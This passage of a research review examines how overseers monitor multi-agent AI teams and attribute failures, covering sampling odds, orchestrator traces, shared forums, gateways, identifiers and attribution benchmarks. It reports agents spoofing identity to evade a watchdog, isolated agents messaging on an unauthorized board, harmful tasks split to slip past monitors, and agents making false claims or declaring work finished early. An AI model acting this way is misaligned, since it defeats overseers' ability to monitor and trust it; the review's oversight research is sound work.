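The auction's total is so high because each task takes 44 announcements, 44 bids, an award and a report. Nearly all of these are short forms, though, and the auctioneer could post each announcement once for everyone. Anthropic and Cursor have both described how they monitor large teams, but neither used an auction, so conclusions about auctions rest mostly on arithmetic like this.

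Agents' actions need monitoring as well as the messages between them. When an agent opens a file or runs a command, the action appears only in its own trace. The chart that the accounts agent misread, for example, is only in that agent's trace, whichever structure the team uses. These actions add up quickly. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a week-long run at Cursor, a code editor company, in which agents building a web browser made 10 million tool calls.

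### What sampling catches

An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose an incident leaves five messages that would each reveal it, and the overseer reads 10% of all messages. The chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the overseer catches the incident about 41% of the time.

Overseers may also read a telling message without recognizing it. If they read a share *s* of the messages and recognize a telling one with probability *r*, they catch an incident that leaves *k* such messages with probability

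1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ

| Telling messages | Read 10%, recognize all | Read 10%, recognize half | Read 50%, recognize all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well for problems that keep recurring. Lin found that major problems at Cursor usually recurred across many agents and tool calls. For instance, many agents ran the same version-control command at once and interfered with each other. But if an agent leaks the merger report to the rival in a single email, only one message might reveal the leak, and a 10% sample would usually miss it.

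Reading everything that 10% of the agents wrote gives the overseer more context than reading a scattered 10% of messages. But if one agent wrote all five messages that reveal the incident, sampling by agent lowers the chance of catching it from 41% to 10%. Under an orchestrator, the overseer can read all 88 messages in the round and sample only the subagents' traces.

At the scale of Cursor's run, people can't read even 10% of the tool calls. That would be a million calls, and at ten seconds each, one person would need about 2,800 hours. A program has to read the calls first and pass on the few cases that need human review.

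*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-pass check for misuse that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

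These figures concern users who misuse Claude, and they measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would also be too high for a large team of agents. If the team made 10 million tool calls in a week, a monitor with that rate would raise about 600 false alarms an hour. If a second, more careful monitor dismissed 99% of those, people would have about six an hour to check.

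### Reading the orchestrator instead of the whole team

*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical agent systems, gives the usual argument that central control makes oversight possible and provides clear points to intervene, although the controller can become a single point of failure. The greatest advantage of central control for monitoring is that the orchestrator's trace can reveal a plan that no subagent's trace contains.

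Suppose a user wants the merger team to help steal the rival's files. The orchestrator asks one subagent to list the rival's finance staff, another to find the format of their email addresses, and a third to write a message in the style of the rival's bank. Each request could be innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor that reads each subagent's trace separately would miss the harm, which is apparent only when the requests are read together. Since the orchestrator sent all the requests, its trace is the natural one to monitor.

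According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic's monitoring failed during a 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers had split harmful tasks across a system of agents.

In a peer network, the three requests might come from three different agents, and a monitor would have to combine their messages to see the plan. In an auction, the auctioneer's announcements would contain all three requests, unless a contractor took on the whole job and auctioned off the parts itself. Even under an orchestrator, if another company runs a subagent, the monitor can see only what the orchestrator sent to it and what came back.

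#### The case for the orchestrator's messages

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, built a debugging tool on the idea that an orchestrator's messages summarize a run well. Developers use it to find out why the same agent system succeeds in one run and fails in another. Yan and colleagues argue that the orchestrator's instructions reflect the team's aims and progress quite directly, whereas subagents' traces contain a lot of low-level detail. The tool analyzes a run in four steps:

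1. It extracts the orchestrator's messages and sets the subagents' traces aside.
2. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares neighboring messages. When the similarity falls below a set threshold, it marks the start of a new stage.
3. A language model describes what the team learned in each stage, such as "extracted the database schema", and the tool merges descriptions that overlap.
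4. A developer corrects the list, which then serves as a set of checkpoints for comparing runs.

For the merger report, the checkpoints might be the rival's debt, its pending lawsuits and its estimated value. Without reading any of the searches, an overseer could see that the agents in one run never found the lawsuits.

Five developers who tried the tool liked it, and one said it replaced hours of comparing logs line by line. That is good evidence that the orchestrator's messages are a convenient starting point. But Yan and colleagues didn't measure how many problems a developer would miss by reading only those messages.

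#### What the orchestrator missed

Their own case study is a reason for caution. A developer examined five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio but never finished. The agents had to read the current holdings from files, look up prices and exchange rates, and write a program that listed what to buy and sell.

In some runs, the web agent visited the same sites again and again because they had begun to require a CAPTCHA, which it couldn't pass. No error message appeared, so the developer found the cause only by opening the raw logs. In the more successful runs, the orchestrator switched to using a program to fetch the prices, but in the others it didn't detect that the browsing was making no progress.

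Magentic-One's orchestrator is supposed to check at every step whether the team is repeating itself. A monitor that relied on its answers would have missed the repetition, as the orchestrator did. An overseer could avoid this by using a separate program to count repeated visits in the web agent's trace, similar to the stall signals the developer recommended adding to Magentic-One.

The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed while designing the tool asked for access to raw logs for this reason. They wanted to start with an overview and work down to individual messages when something looked wrong. *DiLLS* (2026) takes a similar approach for systems with an orchestrator. It summarizes a run in layers, from whole activities down to single operations, and keeps the complete log of each operation at the bottom.

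Keeping the raw logs matters more as a hierarchy gets deeper. Suppose an agent that summarizes a report keeps any given warning 80% of the time. The warning then has a 64% chance of surviving two summaries and a 51% chance of surviving three. Extra layers reduce what the top orchestrator has to read, but they make its trace less informative. If the contracts agent mentions that the rival may lose a lawsuit, a monitor reading only the top of a four-layer tree could easily miss it.

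### Making peers readable with a forum

If peers send all their messages through a forum or another shared workspace, an overseer can monitor them in one place, as in a hierarchy. Yan and colleagues suggest treating this stream of messages as a "virtual orchestrator" by grouping messages that are close in time and meaning to reconstruct the stages of the work. If there is no shared workspace, they suggest asking each agent to report what it knows and intends in a standard format. Both are proposed extensions to the tool, which currently works only with an orchestrator.

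Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave them the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked independently, each on a section of code it had been told to search. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview:

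| | 45 agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Core directories only |

The comparison overstates the forum group's advantage, because that group had about four times the budget and a much wider search area. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The methods shared only 12 flaws and found mostly different ones, so using both would have found more than either one alone.

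The experiment measured how many flaws the agents found, not how easy the agents were to monitor, but its design is useful for oversight. The forum gave people a record of what the agents told each other, and peer review added a second opinion on each finding. The arbiter added a small amount of hierarchy at the end of the peer network, but it judged only the findings. If an agent had reported a real flaw after doing something it shouldn't have, the arbiter would have had no reason to object.

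The independent agents were easier to monitor in one respect, because each had an assigned area and a simple program could raise an alarm if an agent left it. The agents on the forum chose their own targets, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. That freedom seems to have helped them, but it meant a monitor had no assignment to check their behavior against.

### What a forum leaves out

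The forum is useful for oversight only if the overseer reads it. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they generated datasets for safety research. The researchers mainly followed automated scores, the datasets and summaries. One agent had noted a concern that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. The scores kept rising, and three days passed before anyone opened the notebook, although it was readable throughout.

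Agents also leave things out of their posts. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, some agents never mentioned the facts that only they knew, so a monitor reading only the discussion would not have learned those facts either. An agent's trace might still contain the missing fact, because the agent had to receive it from somewhere.

Posts can also be false. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that acted for different users and shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people. A monitor that reads "the finance director has approved this" should therefore look for the approval itself rather than treat the post as evidence. This problem is becoming more practical as companies put agents into channels that whole teams use. Paliskara and colleagues mention Slack Code, which brings several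 companies' coding agents into shared channels, and OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

Finally, agents can communicate outside the official forum. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI concluded that communication between agents isn't inherently a problem but can create risk, and planned more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. An overseer who monitors only the official forum would miss such messages, so the overseer also has to watch the network connections and shared storage that agents could use to exchange them.

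### How Anthropic and Cursor monitor large teams

Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a lead agent, but monitoring didn't depend on it. Martin and colleagues report that each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. Its only outside connection was to a gateway, a program that forwarded requests to the Claude model, the shared code repository and the shared database.

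A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, but here every message between two agents had to pass through the gateway. The database held the lead's instructions, the tasks and the agents' notes. An overseer could read all their communication in one place, including any messages helpers sent each other without telling the lead. The same set-up would work for a peer network or an auction, so a team can be monitored from a central point without having a central orchestrator.

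The gateway carried requests that left the sandboxes, while the command classifier and the later review covered commands that agents ran inside them. In the merger example, the gateway traffic would show that the valuation agent had received the wrong debt figure, and the accounts agent's commands would show which file the figure came from.

Separate sandboxes were also a practical necessity. When Anthropic tried running the agents on one shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Cursor, however, kept each run on a single large machine, usually with several hundred agents at the peak. Lin reports that this made the system easier to observe, although the disk became a bottleneck.

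#### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor tried giving its agents equal status before it settled on a hierarchy. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents had to lock the file before changing it so that two of them couldn't claim the same task. Some held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

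That file listed every agent and its current task, which should have made it ideal for a monitor, but some agents changed it without taking the lock, and others failed while holding it. A monitor that relied on the file could have reported an agent as busy with a task it had already abandoned. A shared record is reliable only if the agents maintain it properly or the system updates it for them.

Cursor's next designs separated planning from doing. In one version, a single agent had to plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, merge their work and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles. The final design divides them:

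- **Root planner:** It is responsible for the user's whole request and breaks it into tasks, but writes no code.
- **Subplanners:** Each takes full responsibility for one part of the project and can create further subplanners.
- **Workers:** Each works on its own copy of the code, communicates with no other agent during the task, and sends a single report to the planner that requested the work.

The workers' reports are especially useful to a monitor because, besides the finished work, they describe concerns, findings and departures from the plan that a summary might omit. But the workers write these reports themselves and can't report mistakes they don't realize they made.

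An overseer who read only the root planner's trace would see which tasks the planner set but not which worker, if any, had picked them up, because the planner doesn't receive that information. Cursor's logs fill this gap. From early in the project, the company recorded every message, system action and command output with timestamps so that its staff could replay a run. Staff also used Cursor's own AI tools to look for patterns in the logs.

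Cursor also removed a central check, an "integrator" agent that controlled the quality of all code before it was merged, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin judged that it was more efficient to accept a small, steady rate of errors and fix them before release. That may be sensible for bugs in an experimental browser, but it would be a poor rule for payments or confidential emails, which can do harm as soon as they are sent. A check on those actions can avoid the bottleneck if many copies of the monitor run in parallel.

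Cursor's experience suggests that clear responsibilities make a team easier to follow, because an overseer can find out what each agent was supposed to be doing. It doesn't prove that hierarchies are safer, since Cursor changed its structure to get more work done.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures that apply to any structure. Agent identifiers show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring lets someone step in, and activity logs keep a record for later investigation. Each covers something the others don't. For example, a monitor might block the accounts agent from emailing the rival, while the identifier shows which agent tried and the log shows what led up to it.

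#### Knowing which agent acted

An identifier can be as simple as a label on each request an agent sends to an outside service. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people or companies responsible for it. A bank that received a payment request from the merger team could then see whether the agent had permission to spend money and whom to contact if something looked wrong.

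The label is useful only if agents can't change it. In one Anthropic experiment, three agents on a shared server had conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. One planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's so the rival's watchdog program would leave it alone. A system should therefore assign identifiers itself instead of asking agents who they are.

Within one company this is fairly easy, because the company controls the machines its agents run on. It is harder when agents belong to different owners, who would have to agree on a format and on who checks it. The identity rule that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for agent markets would need such an agreement.

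Subagents make monitoring harder still. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one. A gateway like Anthropic's can help by detecting new agents when they request access to a model through it, but it can't detect an agent that gets its model elsewhere.

#### Acting in time and looking back

According to Chan and colleagues, real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending limits, tool restrictions or a ban on sending out confidential information. A monitor can also flag an agent that starts many subagents and pause it until the user confirms. Some problems, including the price-fixing discussed in the section on collusion, are visible only across several agents, so to find them the monitor needs identifiers that show which agents dealt with each other.

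Anthropic's classifier in the Fermat run is a working example of real-time monitoring, and Cursor's complete record of messages and actions is an example of activity logs. Anthropic's self-assessment falls between the two, because it runs after each response but mainly helps people choose what to review. Both companies were monitoring agents on their own systems. People who download a model and run agents on their own hardware can bypass all of this monitoring.

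Even within one system, turning many records into something a person can understand is still an open problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists this among the research the foundation wants to fund, including interactive tools that let people explore and question a group of agents while it runs.

Logs of every action are more useful than summaries of the important ones, especially for working out which agent caused a failure, but they cost more to store and analyze. Chan and colleagues add that some effects appear long after an agent has stopped, so logs may have to outlast the agents. For example, the merger team's wrong debt figure might come to light a year later, when another company buys the rival. If a new agent takes over an old one's memory and task, investigators may need to join the two logs.

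Complete records also create a privacy risk. As agents do more of people's work, records of what the agents do reveal more about those people. The merger team's logs would reveal a secret takeover plan to anyone who could read them, and a central gateway would put all those logs in one place. Real-time monitoring can reduce this risk because a program can check an action without storing it. Where logs are necessary, Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader only as much detail as their purpose requires. A regulator might normally see totals, and see named records only after showing a compelling need.

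## In which structure is it easiest to find the agent that caused a failure?

An orchestrator hierarchy probably makes it easiest to find the responsible agent, because the orchestrator's trace shows which agent had each task. The evidence for this is thin. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, a model that read failed runs found the responsible agent much more often in an orchestrated team than in a debating group or a pipeline, but the orchestrated team's failures were also easier to find for other reasons. There is better evidence that overseers can attribute more failures if they log what each agent received as well as what it produced, which they can do in any structure.

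### Replaying a run with one step corrected

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the decisive error. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An investigator takes a failed run *τ*, keeps everything before step *t*, and replaces agent *i*'s action at that step with a correct one. The later steps then follow from the correction, giving a new run *τ*′. The error is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

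Investigators can test for a decisive error by counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the system with one suspected error corrected. For the merger report, it would work like this:

1. Restore the state of the whole team just before the accounts agent read the chart.
2. Replace its answer of $105 million with $10.5 million.
3. Let the other agents carry on, so that the valuation agent subtracts the new figure.
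4. Check whether the report now recommends the deal.
5. Repeat the test for any other suspicious step.

The report would also recommend the deal if the investigator corrected the valuation agent's price, but the accounts agent is responsible because its error came first.

Agents vary from run to run, so suppose that correcting the debt figure fixes the report in only 80% of replays. An investigator who ran a single replay would then have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the accounts agent. With five replays and a majority rule, that chance falls to about 6%. But testing all 25 steps of a run five times each would take 125 partial reruns, and the investigator has to know the right answer to supply the correction. Replay is therefore better for checking a step that is already under suspicion than for searching a whole run for the error.

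In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a less compute-intensive version on TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failed runs. A model names up to three suspicious steps and predicts what each would have produced without the mistake. The system then reruns the task up to each of those steps, changes the agent's instructions to prevent the mistake, and observes the next three steps. The model identified 33.3% of decisive steps this way, up from 30.3%. The three steps after the change show whether the team's behavior improves, but not whether the whole run would have succeeded.

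*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model judges whether a correction would have saved the run, without rerunning it. Human experts who label failed runs usually make this judgment without a rerun too.

Replay is simplest when agents take turns, and the formal definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Magentic-One fits this assumption quite well. Peers that work at the same time don't fit it, and they are harder to replay because a corrected message may arrive earlier or later than the original did and change the order in which the others act. An overseer who wants to replay a peer network should record each message's content and arrival time.

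### Who should have caught the mistake?

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. A mistake doesn't yet count as decisive if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. Responsibility passes to the later agent if it misses the mistake.

The two rules can give different answers for the same merger report:

| Arrangement | Earliest-error rule | Missed-check rule |
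|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator must check figures against their sources | Accounts agent | Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator only combines the results | Accounts agent | Accounts agent |
| Peers, with nobody assigned to check | Accounts agent | Accounts agent |
| Peers, with the valuation agent assigned to check | Accounts agent | Valuation agent |

Hierarchies often assign such duties, but peer networks often don't, as Cursor found when none of its equal agents took responsibility for the whole project. If nobody had the job of checking the debt figure, an investigator can still find the agent that misread the chart, but the fault for letting the error through lies with whoever designed the team.

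Written instructions also help an investigator separate mistakes in a plan from mistakes in carrying it out. Under the rules Liao and colleagues use, the agent that wrote an instruction is responsible if the instruction was wrong or ambiguous. If the instruction was sound, the agent that received it is responsible for not following it. These rules are easy to apply to an orchestrator's team because the orchestrator writes an instruction for every task. Peers that choose their own work may leave no instruction to check.

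The missed-check rule can leave the original fault in place. If the orchestrator takes the blame, its developers may improve its checking without fixing the accounts agent that misreads charts. It is safer for overseers to record both the agent that introduced the error and the agent that should have caught it.

The choice of rule also makes blame statistics hard to compare. Chen and colleagues attributed between 18% and 29% of failures to orchestrators and planners, depending on the system, and about half to agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other practical work. Zhu and colleagues attributed 67.7% to orchestrators. The two groups studied different systems under different rules, so neither result gives a general failure rate for orchestrators.

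### Collections of failed runs

Researchers measure attribution methods on benchmarks, collections of failed runs with the responsible agent and step already labeled. Zhang and colleagues built the first well-known one, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Magentic-One produced 58 of the failures, and the rest came from teams assembled automatically by a program called CaptainAgent. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them before discussing the difficult cases. The best automated methods at the time found the responsible agent with 53.5% accuracy and the step with 14.2% accuracy.

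Labeling failures by hand is slow, so *Who&When Pro* (2026) created them on purpose. It replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Who&When Pro* kept a run only if the error changed the result from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known point of error. The original run served as the counterfactual, since the same system had succeeded without the error.

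Both collections assume that an agent caused the failure. MAST, a list of 14 failure types that researchers drew from more than 1,600 traces, is useful because it includes other causes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST's main lesson is that poor coordination and design flaws do as much harm as mistakes by individual models. If the merger team's designers never told the agents which units to use, replacing the accounts agent wouldn't solve the problem. MAST classifies whole runs, so it can suggest what kind of repair the team needs but can't identify the step that went wrong.

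Sometimes a defect in the task causes the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates agents' failures from task defects such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken software environments. Its human annotators scored 0.929 for agreement on this distinction, where 1 is perfect agreement. It therefore makes sense to check whether any agent was at fault before trying to identify which one.

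### An orchestrated team, a debate and a pipeline

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) comes closest to comparing structures. It tests eight attribution methods on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and Who&When Pro. In the simplest method, all-at-once, a model receives the whole trace and has to identify the agent and step that caused the failure. BLADE is also the name of the paper's own method.

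| System | Failures | Runs | All-at-once: agent | All-at-once: step | BLADE: agent | BLADE: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (orchestrator) | Injected | 811 | 80.4% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN (debate) | Injected | 152 | 59.9% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT (pipeline) | Injected | 81 | 46.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Magentic-One (orchestrator) | Natural | 58 | 50.0% | 24.1% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
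| CaptainAgent teams | Natural | 126 | 64.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

On injected errors, every method was best at finding the responsible agent in Magentic-One. The lowest score there was 74.6%, while the highest for DyLAN or MetaGPT was 65.4%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the small numbers of DyLAN and MetaGPT runs leave margins of error of roughly 8 and 11 percentage points.

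MetaGPT's 46.9% for naming the right agent is misleadingly low. The all-at-once method uses separate questions for the agent and the step, so its two answers can conflict. It named the right step in 54.3% of runs, so blaming the agent that acted at that step would have been right at least that often.

BLADE avoids this conflict by choosing a step and then naming the agent that acted there. It works in three stages:

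1. For each step, a model identifies any earlier step that it relies on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. The model examines up to two sources for each step and judges how the agent used them. For example, the agent may have used a source faithfully, misread it, treated an unverified claim as fact or passed on an existing error.
3. The model reads the whole trace again, together with these findings, and chooses the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

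In the merger example, BLADE should find that the accounts agent misread its source and that the valuation agent passed on an existing error. But it might instead find that the valuation agent treated an unverified claim as fact, which BLADE counts as a new error. Which finding applies depends on whether the valuation agent was supposed to check the figure, so clear duties would help here too.

Guo and colleagues found that knowing which steps relied on which gave mixed results. Checking how agents had used the information raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four groups they examined. The agent that caused a failure was still easier to find in Magentic-One than in MetaGPT, but BLADE reduced the difference from 33.5 points to 18.6, so a good part of the original gap between the structures came from the attribution method.

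### Why the hierarchy's lead may be misleading

Guo and colleagues took their runs from a benchmark whose developers wanted to test attribution methods, not structures. The runs differ in ways that affect how hard it is to find the error, including where the error comes in the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tried a rule that ignores the text and always names the last step or always the next-to-last, whichever suits the system better. It was right in 56.0% of the injected Magentic-One runs but in none of the DyLAN runs:

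| System | All-at-once finds the step | Position rule finds the step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 78.7% | 56.0% | 22.7 points |
| MetaGPT | 54.3% | 17.3% | 37.0 points |
| DyLAN | 52.6% | 0% | 52.6 points |

Measured against this rule, all-at-once did best on the debating group and worst on the hierarchy. This means that the raw scores come from tests of unequal difficulty. It doesn't prove that debates are easier to investigate, since all-at-once may not have relied on position.

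Chen and colleagues found that natural failures in Magentic-One instead cluster near the start of a run, when the orchestrator makes its plan and hands out the first tasks. These early errors are also the hardest to find. The attribution method identified the decisive step 8% of the time when that step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look reasonable until much later, when a search fails or two results conflict. A benchmark with most of its errors near the end therefore leaves out much of what makes a hierarchy difficult to investigate.

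The faulty step is also harder to find in longer runs. On injected Magentic-One failures, all-at-once found it in 74.4% of runs with four to seven agent steps, but in 52.6% of longer ones. The text runs in Who&When Pro average 5.9 steps, according to Jin and colleagues, while the natural Magentic-One runs in Who&When average about 29 model calls.

All-at-once performed much worse on those natural runs, finding the agent in 50.0% of them and the step in 24.1%, compared with 80.4% and 78.7% on injected failures. The system was the same, so a change of structure did not cause the drop. For finding the step, the drop is about twice the gap between Magentic-One and DyLAN.

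The evidence that the failing agent is easiest to find in a hierarchy is therefore suggestive at best. A fair test would give the same tasks to an orchestrated team, a peer network and an auction, let failures occur naturally, and compare runs of similar length with equally complete records.

### What a fuller record adds

An investigator who can see only what each agent wrote may be unable to tell which one caused a failure. Suppose the merger team's log shows that the valuation agent subtracted $105 million. The agent may have received that figure, or it may have received $10.5 million and misread it. A record of its input would settle the question. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark are impossible to attribute reliably because it records only outputs.

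TraceElephant keeps each agent's complete input and output, any tool results, and details of the system's set-up, such as its prompts and design. Chen and colleagues removed some of this information and measured the effect. The attribution method, which ran on GPT-4o, could browse a trace and open individual steps:

| Available record | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
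| No set-up details | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised accuracy in finding the step from 17% to 30%, a relative improvement of 76%, compared with 22% for finding the agent. Inputs affected accuracy more than set-up details did, particularly for finding the step.

By contrast, the method performed almost equally well on two differently organized teams. Captain-Agent, the version of CaptainAgent in TraceElephant, assembles a new team for each task, while Magentic-One has fixed roles. With full records, the method found the responsible agent in 67.1% of Captain-Agent failures and 67.0% of Magentic-One failures, and the responsible step in 30.6% and 30.8%. Some other methods showed larger differences, but neither system's failures were consistently easier to trace.

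Both of these teams have a central coordinator, so the result doesn't show whether a peer network would be harder to investigate. The evidence that recording matters is stronger than the evidence that structure does, because Chen and colleagues compared the same failures with and without the extra information. An overseer could probably find the faulty agent more easily in a peer network that logs every input than in a hierarchy that keeps only the subagents' final reports. Such logs might also help more in a peer network than in a hierarchy, since an agent that hears from four others could have picked up a wrong figure from any of them, but nobody has tested this directly.

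### Clues that injected errors leave behind

Who&When Pro has far more runs than the hand-labeled benchmarks, but the wording of its injected errors can reveal them. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it could not check for contradictions with earlier steps. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs of one system, ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

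ALFAgent's runs contained another clue, because the steps after the developers injected an error had no written reasoning. Naming the last step with any reasoning was therefore right in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained small language models on these labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help an overseer with a real failure.

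The classifier test covered only the two systems that record reasoning at each step, so it doesn't show that the same clues inflated the scores for Magentic-One, DyLAN or MetaGPT. But Guo and colleagues did find a leak in Magentic-One, where the orchestrator's progress ledger kept a copy of each instruction. In 636 of the 811 runs, the injected step was the only one that differed from its copy. They removed this information before running their tests.

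ReCast shows that injected failures can be much easier to trace than natural ones. Jin and colleagues' method examines a language model's internal activity as the model reads each step, then ranks the steps by how likely they are to be decisive. It ranked the right step first in 91.4% of the injected failures tested from Who&When Pro, but in only 33.3% of the natural Magentic-One failures in Who&When. Two other 2026 methods, which work quite differently, had similar results on those natural failures, with BLADE reaching 31.0% and Liao and colleagues' method 32.8%. None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

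An overseer choosing an attribution tool should therefore ask for its results on natural failures. How a benchmark scores answers also matters. On Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they counted only answers that named exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%. A tool that performs well on the first measure could lead an overseer to suspend a whole team because of one faulty agent.

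### When experts disagree about blame

Even a perfect record may support more than one answer about what caused the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

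According to In and colleagues, such disagreement is often reasonable because there may be several good ways to do a task. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing a program, while another may accept starting with the program. For the merger report, one expert might blame the accounts agent for misreading the chart, and another might blame the valuation agent for accepting a debt figure ten times too high.

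The 56.1% figure probably overstates the disagreement about which agent was mainly responsible. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the differences may reflect how strict they were about minor mistakes. Chen and colleagues' experts, who had to name one agent and one step, agreed fairly well before any discussion. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

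In et al. suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that developers start with the errors everyone recognizes. When they used language models in place of the experts, asking three different models once each gave a ranking closer to the experts' than asking one model three times. On the Magentic-One runs, the best mixture scored 0.50 and the best single model 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. An overseer can use this approach in any structure, and a list of two or three likely causes is often more useful than one uncertain verdict.

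Clear duties should reduce this kind of disagreement. If the valuation agent's instructions require it to compare the debt with last year's accounts, the experts are less likely to disagree about whether it should have noticed the error. This gives hierarchies an advantage when their orchestrators write precise instructions, but peers can have written duties too.

### What a contract settles about responsibility

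There are no auctions in Who&When, TraceElephant, In and colleagues' benchmark, or the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro. The case for auctions therefore rests on reasoning about contracts. An auction's record shows who the contractor is and what result it promised, which eases the problem Holmström identified in teams whose members produce only a joint output.

Guo and colleagues borrowed part of BLADE from research on contracts between pieces of software. A contract states what one component must supply and what the other must return. If the input breaks the contract, the component that supplied it is at fault, and if only the output does, the component that produced it is at fault.

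The same test works for the merger report. Suppose the valuation contract requires the buyer to supply the correct debt and the contractor to subtract it from the value of the business. The contractor subtracted correctly, so it kept its promise, but the debt figure it received was wrong. The buyer got that figure under another contract, in which the accounts agent promised to report the debt exactly as stated in the rival's accounts. An investigator can show that the accounts agent broke its promise with two checks and no replay.

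This works only if the terms are precise enough to check. If the accounts agent had promised its "best estimate" of the debt, a misread chart might not break the contract. Two contractors can also meet their contracts and still produce a bad report. The accounts agent might deliver the bank debt, as its contract requires, while the valuation agent assumes that the figure also includes leases. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the two contracts.

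Contracts can also make one agent pay for a failure that another caused. If the valuation agent had agreed to guarantee all its inputs, it would owe the buyer compensation for the wrong price, even though the accounts agent misread the chart. Such a guarantee may be a sensible way to encourage agents to check their inputs, but an overseer who removed only the agent that paid would leave the faulty one in the market.

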